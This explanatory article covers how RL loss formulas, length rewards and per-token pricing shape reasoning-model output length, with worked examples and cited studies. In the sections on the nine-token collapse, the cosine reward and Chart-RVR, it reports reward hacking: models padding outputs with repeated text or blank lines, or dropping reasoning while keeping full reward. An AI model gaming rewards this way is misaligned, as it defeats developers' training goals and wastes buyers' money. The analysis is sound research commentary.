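# Output-length gaming in reasoning models: what training rewards and inference pricing do to the length of reasoning

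## What decides how long a reasoning model's output is, and who pays for it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The chain of thought is often many times the length of the answer. Developers train these models with scoring rules that can favour longer or shorter outputs, and companies then sell the output by length. Output-length gaming is a change in length that comes from how length is scored or priced rather than from what the answer needs.

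Length is measured in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Models read and write text in tokens, and sellers price their models by the token. The tokens a model writes on the way to an answer are called reasoning tokens. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide for programmers, says that these tokens make up the model's chain of thought, which users see only in summary. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning from users since September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the most interesting new feature was that reasoning tokens did not appear in the response but were still billed as output.

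### How an output ends

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and everything written so far, and the software draws one. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the output as finished. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as stopping when the model produces that token or when the token budget runs out.

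Output length therefore depends on the probability, at each step, that the model produces the end-of-sequence token. If that probability were always 1 in 1,000, outputs would average 1,000 tokens, and halving it would double the average. In practice, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a calculation and jumps once an answer is complete, so anything that postpones the complete answer also tends to lengthen the output. A "wait" that starts another check of finished work can add hundreds of tokens without any change in how the model treats the end-of-sequence token. Many reasoning models also write a marker between the chain of thought and the answer, and the probability of that marker largely determines the length of the hidden chain of thought.

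Sometimes an output is long because the model fails to stop, which need not involve anyone's incentives. In *The Reasoning Tax*, a benchmarking study from the server maker Lenovo, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off generated 870,000 output tokens on a test of instruction following, while the version with reasoning switched on generated 48,000. They suspected a missed stop token, endless repetition or a formatting breakdown, and excluded both versions from their averages.

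A length limit sets the maximum number of tokens an output may contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's flagship model, gives a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, and buyers can set a lower one for each request. Cutting an output off at the limit is called truncation. A reasoning model's limit covers both hidden and visible tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its main guide to the subject, warns that a request can therefore hit the limit before any visible text appears, so the buyer pays for reasoning but receives no answer. The guide recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

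### How training changes the probabilities

A model's first set of probabilities comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The long chains of thought owe much to a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result, as it can with a maths problem that has a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The loop has four steps:

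1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. A checking program scores every rollout, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software compares each score with a baseline. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update to the model raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a negative one. The updated model then writes the next batch.

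A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of such methods, set out how it computes the advantage. Take a rollout's reward, subtract the average reward of its group, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

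A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rarer correct rollouts are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

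GRPO assigns credit crudely, computing one advantage for the whole rollout and giving it to every token. If a correct rollout of 3,000 tokens reaches the answer after 1,000 and uses the rest to recheck it, the rechecking gets the same +1.73 as the steps that solved the problem. In a wrong rollout, a correct piece of algebra gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that follows it.

Over many rollouts much of this cancels, because the pushes for and against a habit roughly balance if it appears as often in failures as in successes. In this simplified picture, a reward that ignores length should make outputs longer only where longer outputs are more often correct. But GRPO's full loss formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which upsets the balance.

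### Who pays for the tokens

Once a model is on sale, the pricing terms determine who pays for a long chain of thought. Programmers and businesses usually pay per token, at a higher price for output than for input. According to its guide, OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic does the same for its Claude models, according to its page *Thinking*, and Google charges for the sum of output and thinking tokens on its Gemini models.

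OpenAI lists its model GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output tokens. Take a request on which the model writes 8,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 200 tokens, and leave aside the charge for the question:

| | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | 8,000 | $0.160 |
| Visible answer | 200 | $0.004 |
| Total output | 8,200 | $0.164 |

The text the buyer reads accounts for under 3% of the charge. If a quarter of the reasoning tokens were padding that did nothing for the answer, the buyer would waste $0.04 on them, ten times the price of the answer.

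These proportions are plausible. The sample usage record in OpenAI's guide has 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens, and the one in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 312 out of 348. Both records are illustrations, but Wani and colleagues measured benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. Reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost, including input, and more than 99% in several runs. The share is probably lower in everyday use, because benchmarks lean towards hard questions with short answers.

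Buyers get a count of the reasoning tokens but generally not the text. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. It offers a summary written by a different model, and on its recent models it omits even the summary unless the buyer asks for it. The charge is the same either way, because Anthropic bills for the tokens the original model generated. Google also charges for the full thoughts and returns only a summary.

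Price per token is also a poor guide to what a job costs. A better measure is cost per task, which is the number of tokens used multiplied by their price, including any failed attempts the buyer has to pay for. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price in the example. If it could do the same job in 3,000 tokens, the charge would be $0.15, slightly less than the $0.164 above. If the model in the example failed the first time and needed a second run of the same length, its cost would double to $0.328. OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. This is the seller's own claim, but it shows that a company charging by the token can see an advantage in advertising shorter output.

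All of this assumes per-token billing. Under a flat subscription, a longer chain of thought doesn't change the buyer's price, and the provider (the company running the model) pays for the extra computing.

### Three meanings of "gaming"

People use "gaming" for three different things here, and the differences matter for who could fix them.

The most innocent cause is a side effect of the loss formula. Outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of developing reasoning skill. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from how GRPO's formula weights long and short rollouts. In such a case, the reward is sound and doesn't favor length, but the formula that turns it into a model update skews the result, and the developers may not notice.

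In reward exploitation, by contrast, the reward is at fault. A model finds outputs that score well without being what the designers wanted, and training then makes those outputs more common. Wang and colleagues summarize an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preference judgments in two and trained a separate scoring model on each half. The researchers then trained a language model to score well on one scorer and used the other as an independent check. The two scores rose together at first but later diverged, with the scorer used in training overrating the outputs. For that reason, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned scorers to train R1-Zero. Neither example is about length, but models can exploit length too once a designer adds a bonus or penalty for tokens to the reward.

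The remaining meaning of gaming concerns a company and its revenue. A provider that earns money on every output token could choose a model, a default setting or a training target because it produces more tokens, while one that sells flat subscriptions could choose these to produce fewer. Only this kind of gaming requires intent. A model can exploit a reward without aiming to cheat, because the training update strengthens whatever scored well, and a formula has no aims. So a provider can profit from needlessly long reasoning without gaming anything, if the length is left over from training and nobody chose it for the money. The case is harder if a provider discovers the excess and keeps it for the revenue, but this probably counts as intentional.

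### Why length alone proves nothing

Any of these causes could explain the 8,000 reasoning tokens in the example, or the problem may have required that many. Anthropic makes the standard argument for reasoning, which is that a model answering in a single pass has to be right on the first try, with no scratch work and no chance to abandon a bad approach. This is a serious handicap on a proof or a stubborn bug.

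Wani and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves relative to the extra tokens generated, using 151 runs over seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the number of generated tokens grew. A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as the break-even point. That threshold is a convention, and a hospital would presumably set it differently from a chatbot company. The differences between tasks are more informative. Reasoning scored highest on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems in which each step depends on the last, and it also scored well on programming tasks. It scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic knowledge, where further reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

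Increasing the amount of reasoning in models that already reason gave mixed results. Many products have an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons, and the study compared adjacent or distant levels. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and lowered it by 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The gain deserves more trust than the loss because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 1.7 points is about three of them. The study gives no error margins for these comparisons. It is reasonable to conclude that extra reasoning sometimes fails to improve accuracy, but it is less certain that it lowers accuracy.

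Comparing long outputs with short ones is also misleading because hard problems tend to lead to longer reasoning and also produce more wrong answers. Long outputs can then look worse on average even if every added token helped. Conversely, text that looks like careful thought may not be useful. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more self-checking phrases than its base model, but responses with self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

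Testing a claim of gaming therefore requires comparing two versions of the system on the same questions, one with the suspect loss formula, reward or payment rule and one without it, and measuring both output length and answer quality. If removing it shortens the outputs and the answers stay as good, the missing tokens were padding.

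## Why can output length change when the reward never mentions it?

In GRPO, the reward determines whether an update raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's tokens. How far each token moves also depends on the loss formula, and that formula contains the rollout's length. Leaving out a safeguard called clipping, training maximizes

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t A_i · ρ_(i,t)

Here L_i is the length of rollout i in tokens and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_(i,t) is the updated model's probability for token t divided by the probability the model gave it when writing the rollout. The formula averages first over the tokens in each rollout and then over the G rollouts, so each token's weight in the update is A_i / L_i, apart from the shared factor 1/G. If two rollouts have the same advantage, a token in the longer one counts for less.

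### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times, with one correct and one wrong answer at 200 tokens, and one of each at 800. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the wrong ones. Dividing each advantage by the rollout's length gives each token a weight of +0.005 in the short correct rollout and +0.00125 in the long correct one, compared with −0.005 in the short wrong rollout and −0.00125 in the long wrong one.

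Liu and colleagues concluded from this that GRPO reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, which trains the model to favour shorter answers when it is right. They also concluded that GRPO penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, which trains it to favour longer answers when it is wrong.

These effects don't automatically make the average output longer. In the example, stopping at 200 tokens gains 0.005 from the correct rollout and loses 0.005 from the wrong one, and the long rollouts cancel in the same way. More generally, the update behaves roughly as if the reward for a rollout were A_i / L_i, which would average zero at every length if outputs of every length were right equally often. The division also doesn't encourage quick guessing if guesses are wrong more often than the rest of the group, because their average advantage is then negative and dividing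 by a small L makes the penalty larger.

The bias matters when the text so far gives some indication of whether the attempt will succeed. Suppose an attempt has gone wrong beyond recovery after 200 tokens. If the model stops there, each token gets a weight of −0.005. If it continues to 800 tokens and gives the same wrong answer, each gets −0.00125. Over many rollouts, the model becomes less likely to stop when its work resembles work that usually fails. After a correct solution the pressure reverses, because another 600 tokens of rechecking would cut each token's weight from +0.005 to +0.00125. Dividing by length should therefore make correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer, so its effect on average length depends on how often the model fails.

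### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces each rollout's own length with a constant, such as the length limit. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes another training algorithm, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the example the total is 2,000, which amounts to dividing every rollout by the average length of 500. With a constant of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO, the weights per token are:

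| Rollout | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |

The difference in scale between the last two columns is unimportant, since it mostly acts like a different learning rate. In both columns, each token's weight no longer depends on the length of the rollout, so making a failed attempt longer doesn't reduce the penalty per token. The drawback is that long rollouts now have more influence in total. Under GRPO, every rollout in the example has a total weight of 1, whereas under DAPO or Dr. GRPO an 800-token failure has four times the total weight of a 200-token one. *DAPO* defends this on the grounds that a pattern of text should be encouraged or discouraged equally wherever it appears.

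To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Outputs got longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Once the reward's improvement slowed, outputs kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra maths pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

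The answers stayed as good when the researchers removed the suspect formula, so by that test some of GRPO's extra length was padding. In a separate run, they used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight graphics processors, so removing the division by length is at least compatible with strong results. But Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight rollouts, that standard deviation is 0.33 for a problem the model solves once and 0.5 for one it solves four times, so GRPO multiplies the raw advantages by three and two respectively. Removing this step changes how much the model learns from hard and easy problems, which could also affect length.

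The ByteDance team had a more practical reason for its change. In long GRPO runs, it noticed that excessively long outputs often contained gibberish or repeated words, which GRPO barely penalized because each token counted for so little. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding its improvements one at a time. *DAPO* reports 30% on AIME 2024 for plain GRPO and 50% for the full recipe, but the change from per-rollout to token-level averaging raised the score only from 41% to 42%. The gain may have been small because the recipe already discouraged over-long outputs in another way. The team values the change mainly for steadier training and healthier growth in length.

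### Longer outputs without a higher reward

The division also affects Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO's published formula sums over tokens without dividing by the length of the output, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined divided by it, and that the discrepancy predated GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the software packs text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by the length means dividing by a constant.

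Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this division does to PPO. The authors are at the company Wand AI. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. When the actual reward differs from the last prediction, PPO passes this surprise, R, back through the output and shrinks it by a factor λ at each token. With λ at its usual 0.95, the last token gets all of it, the one before gets 95%, and a token 100 steps earlier gets about 0.6%. In a long output these shares add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 20, however many tokens there are. Dividing by the length T then gives, apart from an error term,

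average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

A wrong answer with R = −0.5 has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A right answer with R = +1 has a loss of −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. Training reduces the loss, so it favours long wrong answers and short right ones, as in GRPO. If the software summed over tokens instead of averaging, the formula would no longer contain T.

The result depends on the value network staying imperfect. If it learned to predict every failure exactly, R would be zero and the pressure would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changing its predictions too quickly keeps them from becoming exact.

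They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every rollout received the same reward of −0.5. Outputs grew as the loss fell, and the authors treat this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes outputs longer. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because, with the reward fixed, their formula gives a lower loss to longer outputs whatever made them longer. The growth itself is more persuasive because every output earned the same reward, so training cannot have been rewarding better reasoning.

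This is why Fatemi and colleagues say that the effect is not reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. The longer outputs scored no higher, and the change came from how the software turned rewards into a loss. A developer who saw the outputs grow and inspected the reward would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

Their analysis also predicts that outputs should shrink on problems the model can sometimes solve. They tested this on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts on average. As accuracy rose, length fell on every set, under both PPO and GRPO. They also used PPO to train two such models on only eight maths problems, with no reward for brevity. Average length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy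 rose slightly for both models, but only because of a science test; on all three maths tests, it fell by between one and just over three points.

Fatemi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about GRPO, although both predict the same pattern. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer output adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number it is divided by. These effects do cancel out in a rollout's total weight, which is 1 at either length in the four-rollout example. But training changes the probability of individual tokens, and the weight of each token differs by a factor of four between the two lengths.

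They offer a different explanation, based on the end-of-sequence token. A wrong rollout has a negative advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the token that ended it, and the model becomes less likely to stop there. But the same update lowers the probability of every other token in the rollout, including the tokens the model chose when it could have stopped. The argument would also apply to Dr. GRPO, which does not have the length bias. It therefore does not show by itself that outputs get longer overall, and the account based on per-token weights is more convincing.

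### Why GSPO tends to shorten outputs

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 successor to GRPO, is meant to be more stable when training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It keeps the division by length but changes the clipping.

Training software usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Clipping keeps the model from moving too far from the version that generated them by ignoring tokens whose probabilities have already changed enough. GRPO clips each token separately. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and ignores the rollout if that ratio leaves the permitted range.

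Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan explain in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) how GSPO's clipping method shortens outputs. Clipping whole rollouts removes many more tokens from the update than clipping individual tokens does. GSPO users also commonly adopt a setting from DAPO that lets probabilities rise further than they can fall, and the Meituan runs used limits of 0.25% upwards and 0.2% downwards. Training makes correct rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely, so the wrong ones reach their limit sooner and more of them drop out of the update.

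Suppose both wrong rollouts in the four-rollout example drop out. The remaining weights are +0.005 for the short correct answer and +0.00125 for the long one, with nothing to offset them. The model then learns mostly from correct answers, and four times as much per token from the short one.

The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each rollout's term by the rollout's own length. This cancels the division, so every token again has a weight that depends only on the advantage. The researchers trained two models with each algorithm and measured average output length on validation problems:

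| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

Accuracy also improved. On AIME 2024, the smaller model went from 11.8% with GSPO to 14.7% with LUSPO, and the larger one went from 76.7% to 83.6%. The larger model gained much more on AIME 2025, going from 59.2% to 76.3%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain amounts to less than one problem, while the larger model's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about five.

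Removing a length bias shortened wrong answers under GRPO, but under GSPO it lengthened outputs by 50% to 60% and improved accuracy. At least for the larger model, GSPO had probably been cutting useful reasoning. A developer who checked only whether the bias made outputs expensive would miss this kind of damage.

### How much difference does it make under GRPO?

Liu, Yin and colleagues accept that GRPO has the bias but say its effect is limited because correct and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to each update. This fits the cancellation in the four-rollout example. It is harder to reconcile with the GRPO runs in which wrong answers kept getting longer, but both can be true if the bias has little effect in most updates and builds up on problems that the model keeps failing.

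Their experiments also show that the choice of training problems can matter more than the loss formula. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on ViRL39K, a set of science and diagram questions. When only the loss formula differed, outputs became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. After the researchers added 17,000 maths problems, outputs became longer under GSPO too. They attribute the reversal to the more complex reasoning that the maths problems require. If so, the benefit of longer attempts outweighed GSPO's tendency to shorten outputs in this case.

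Some of the growth under GRPO probably has the same cause. Outputs also grew under Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, and the reward rose with them. Fatemi and colleagues instead argue that wrong answers make the model more verbose, the extra text occasionally leads to a right answer, and training then reinforces that success regardless of its length. Useful reasoning could then start as a side effect of the loss. This explanation is plausible early in training on hard problems, but it does not account for the continued growth under a length-neutral loss.

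The lengths of finished outputs cannot settle the matter, because differences in problem difficulty can make wrong answers longer than correct ones without any bias in the loss. In data that Fatemi and colleagues collected, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 used an average of 3,204 tokens for correct answers on a maths benchmark and 10,436 for wrong ones, which is the pattern the division should produce. But Phi-4, a Microsoft model they included as a non-reasoning model, also used more tokens for wrong answers, with 1,107 compared with 529 for correct ones.

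GRPO doesn't always lengthen outputs, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about sound, average length under plain GRPO held steady briefly and then fell almost to zero. The authors conclude that the model had learned to give terse answers that earned the reward without reasoning. This is consistent with the bias towards short correct answers, but also with the simpler explanation that written reasoning didn't help the model answer the questions.

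The KL penalty, an optional loss term that discourages the model from moving away from its starting version, can also affect length. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, using the same starting model that had produced longer and longer outputs under PPO. Every rollout failed, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty drove training. Outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short outputs incur a smaller penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO's outputs also became shorter as the KL penalty was reduced, with less thorough answers and some that contained no reasoning at all. The authors blame per-rollout averaging and report that DAPO's token-level loss mitigated the problem.

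Given these results, it is hard to predict from the name of the algorithm whether outputs will get longer or shorter, because the success rate on the training problems, the clipping range and the KL penalty all matter. GRPO's division by length introduces a real bias that is easy to correct, but the evidence does not support the claim that it caused most of the growth in reasoning length since R1.

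### A collapse to nine tokens

Length can also swing sharply under a loss that does not divide by each rollout's length. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. They wanted the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. The reward was +3 for the right choice and −3 for the wrong one, with up to 1 point added or subtracted depending on how well the output followed the required format. The reward did not depend on length or on the quality of the explanation.

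In one version, they applied DAPO's loss without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. Near step 24,000, output length shot up and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model now produced only the text that the format and the answer required.

Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking. The label fits better here than in the PPO experiment with four unsolvable problems, because an answer with no reasoning could receive the full reward, which the designers did not want. It is less clear why the outputs grew sharply at first. Training may have become unstable, and many outputs may have hit the 3,600-token limit before giving an answer. Very short outputs would then have scored far better than the rest of their group, and training would have reinforced them quickly.

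The reasoning seems to have done little for accuracy. The model from this version chose correctly on 72.7% of test pairs, counting a pair only if its choice stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places. A version that first learned from examples of reasoning, and continued to write coherent explanations, scored 71.4%. A model trained to output only the choice, with no reinforcement learning, did best at 77.1%. A nine-token output would save money for a buyer who wanted only the prediction, but it would be useless to someone who needed to check the reasons. The reward did not distinguish between these cases.

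Switching to Dr. GRPO did not reliably preserve the reasoning. Even after learning from examples, the model wrote less and less as training went on. It often ended up giving superficial justifications, such as preferring an idea because it was more recent when neither description included a date. A length-neutral loss removes one source of distortion, but it gives the model no reason to keep writing text that the reward does not measure.

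The researchers also tried to fix the original version by penalizing any response shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice.

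## What happens when the reward pays or charges for length?

Mule and colleagues encouraged longer responses simply by penalizing short ones. Other developers have added more elaborate terms to the reward that reward or penalize extra tokens. Training with any of these terms directly pushes length up or down, even if the loss formula has no length bias.

### The cosine reward

Developers who reward length usually want the model to keep working on problems it gets wrong. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, took two models that had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. They trained both on maths problems with PPO and a plain reward of 1 for each correct answer. Outputs grew until many hit the length limit, and accuracy fell.

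To steady the growth, the researchers designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length. For an output of L tokens and a limit of L_max, it is

R(L) = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

Here r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward just below the limit. The cosine only provides a smooth curve between the two. The values depend on how the output ends:

- For a correct answer, the reward starts at +2 and falls to +1 as the output gets longer.
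- For a wrong answer, it starts at −10 and rises to 0.
- An output that reaches the limit gets −10.

With the limit of 14,336 tokens used in these runs, the formula gives:

| Output length | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 tokens | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just below the limit | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

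Below the length limit, a correct answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one. The reward falls slightly with length when the answer is correct and rises a lot with length when it is wrong.

Whether the reward favors short or long outputs depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that extra reasoning doesn't help on some problem, so the model is right with probability p at any length. A very short output earns 2p − 10(1 − p) on average, while an output just below the limit earns p. The long output earns more when p is below 10/11, or about 91%, so on such problems the reward favors extra tokens even if they don't improve accuracy.

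In the experiments, the cosine reward kept the output lengths and training accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B more stable than the plain reward did, and the model scored better on separate tests. But the result depends on the reward values. When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to +10, outputs grew explosively and the model became worse at finishing within the limit. Outputs were also longer when the reward for a correct answer fell with length from +6 to +5 than when it fell from +10 to +9, with the wrong-answer values unchanged. The researchers interpret this as learned risk aversion. If a quick correct answer gets +10 and a quick wrong one gets −10, answering early has a positive expected reward when the model is right more than half the time. With +6 for a quick correct answer, the model has to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

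### Repetition and the penalty for it

With enough training, the model gamed the cosine reward by repeating text to lengthen its output on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. The researchers counted the word "alternatively" as a sign of trying another approach, and the model used it less often. The model therefore explored less as its output grew, even though the reward for extra tokens was meant to encourage exploration.

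The remedy was a penalty on repeated text. A program checks each sequence of 40 tokens in the output, and if the same sequence has appeared before, every token in it receives a reward of −0.05. At its steepest, the cosine reward for a wrong answer rises by about 0.0011 per extra token, so the penalty on a repeated token is roughly 45 times the most it could add.

The researchers found that the repetition penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, rather than as one deduction at the end. They also reduced the penalty for tokens farther before the repetition, in some runs by a further 1% for each token of distance, so that a token 500 places earlier received less than 1% of it. Training could then discourage the loop without discouraging the useful work before it.

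Adding the penalty made outputs shorter and improved test scores, so at least some of the missing tokens were padding. But the program catches only exact repeats, so a model that reworded each pass would escape the penalty, and a wrong answer would still get a higher reward for being longer. Yeo and colleagues also report that the length reward encouraged longer outputs more strongly when training accuracy was low, which called for a stronger repetition penalty. They expect models to game any length reward if training continues long enough.

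### Blank lines and longer answers

A much smaller bonus can cause similar trouble. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models of about three billion parameters to answer questions about charts. An output earned one point for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for a length between 150 and 400 tokens. The length point counted as much as a correct answer and was much easier to earn.

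Some models padded their outputs with newline characters or repeated the same redundant step. This usually happened early in training, and the researchers warn that it can make a model collapse and never recover. Small models that did not yet write reliable reasoning were especially prone to this padding when the reward suddenly favoured much longer outputs.

Sinha and colleagues changed the reward to give half a point from 100 tokens and the full point above 150, so that the model could lengthen its outputs gradually. They also gave no length reward to outputs with more than five newlines in a row. The newline rule is as narrow as the check for 40-token repeats, since it blocks one kind of filler while the model is still rewarded for length.

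Their full method also rewards intermediate work that a program can check, such as naming the chart type and reconstructing its data table. With only the rewards for accuracy, format and length, the model scored 76.7% on ChartQA, a standard test of chart questions. Adding the rewards for chart type and table raised this to 81.8%. On EvoChart, which has harder and less familiar charts, the score rose from 38.9% to 51.7%. These results do not isolate the effect of the length reward, but they favour rewarding useful steps over rewarding length.

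A reward can also encourage length without containing a length term. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of maths, science and ordinary user requests. The user requests had no single right answer, so another language model scored each response from −5 to 5. Such scorers often favour longer responses. As training went on, the answers to user requests grew quickly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, probably because the scorer was judging the answers.

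The researchers responded with a penalty based on how much longer the answer is than the reasoning. It is zero up to a gap of 512 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048. A separate penalty takes 0.00025 per token from answers longer than 1,024 tokens and reaches its maximum of −1 at 4,096. The final reward counts both penalties twice.

A 3,000-token answer that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning loses about 3.4 points to the penalties. If the model writes another 1,500 tokens of reasoning without changing the answer, the loss drops to 1.5 points. The formula thus penalizes a long answer but rewards adding reasoning before it, whatever that reasoning contains.

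With the penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, which Zeng and colleagues read as a sign of more deliberate reasoning. But they compared this run with the unpenalized one only on length, which doesn't establish that the extra reasoning improved the answers. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that it did. When they trained on user requests alone, the reasoning and answers both grew sharply after about 50 steps without any substantial reasoning, and they stopped the run at around step 150. Growth was gradual when the training data also included maths and science problems with checkable answers. Those problems may have done more than the penalties to keep the added reasoning useful.

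### A fixed price per token

Most length terms in reasoning research charge for tokens. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount b for every 1,000 tokens:

R = C − b · L / 1,000

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can either work through a problem in 12,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or guess after 500 tokens and be right 50% of the time. The average rewards are:

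| Charge | 12,000-token method | 500-token guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| b = 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| b = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| b = 0.05, correct answers only | 0.36 | 0.4875 |

At b = 0.02, the length penalty for the long method is 12 × 0.02 = 0.24, and its expected reward is still higher than that of guessing. At b = 0.05, the penalty is 0.60, and guessing has the higher expected reward. Training would then make the model guess, although this would cut its accuracy from 90% to 50%.

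The break-even penalty is the gain in accuracy divided by the extra tokens in thousands, or 0.40 / 11.5 ≈ 0.035. A small change near that value can switch which method earns more reward. At b = 0.03, the long method earns 0.54 and the short one 0.485, but at b = 0.04, the long method earns 0.42 and the short one 0.48. If the model has no method of intermediate length, a developer who raises the penalty slightly could eliminate the reasoning instead of making it a little shorter.

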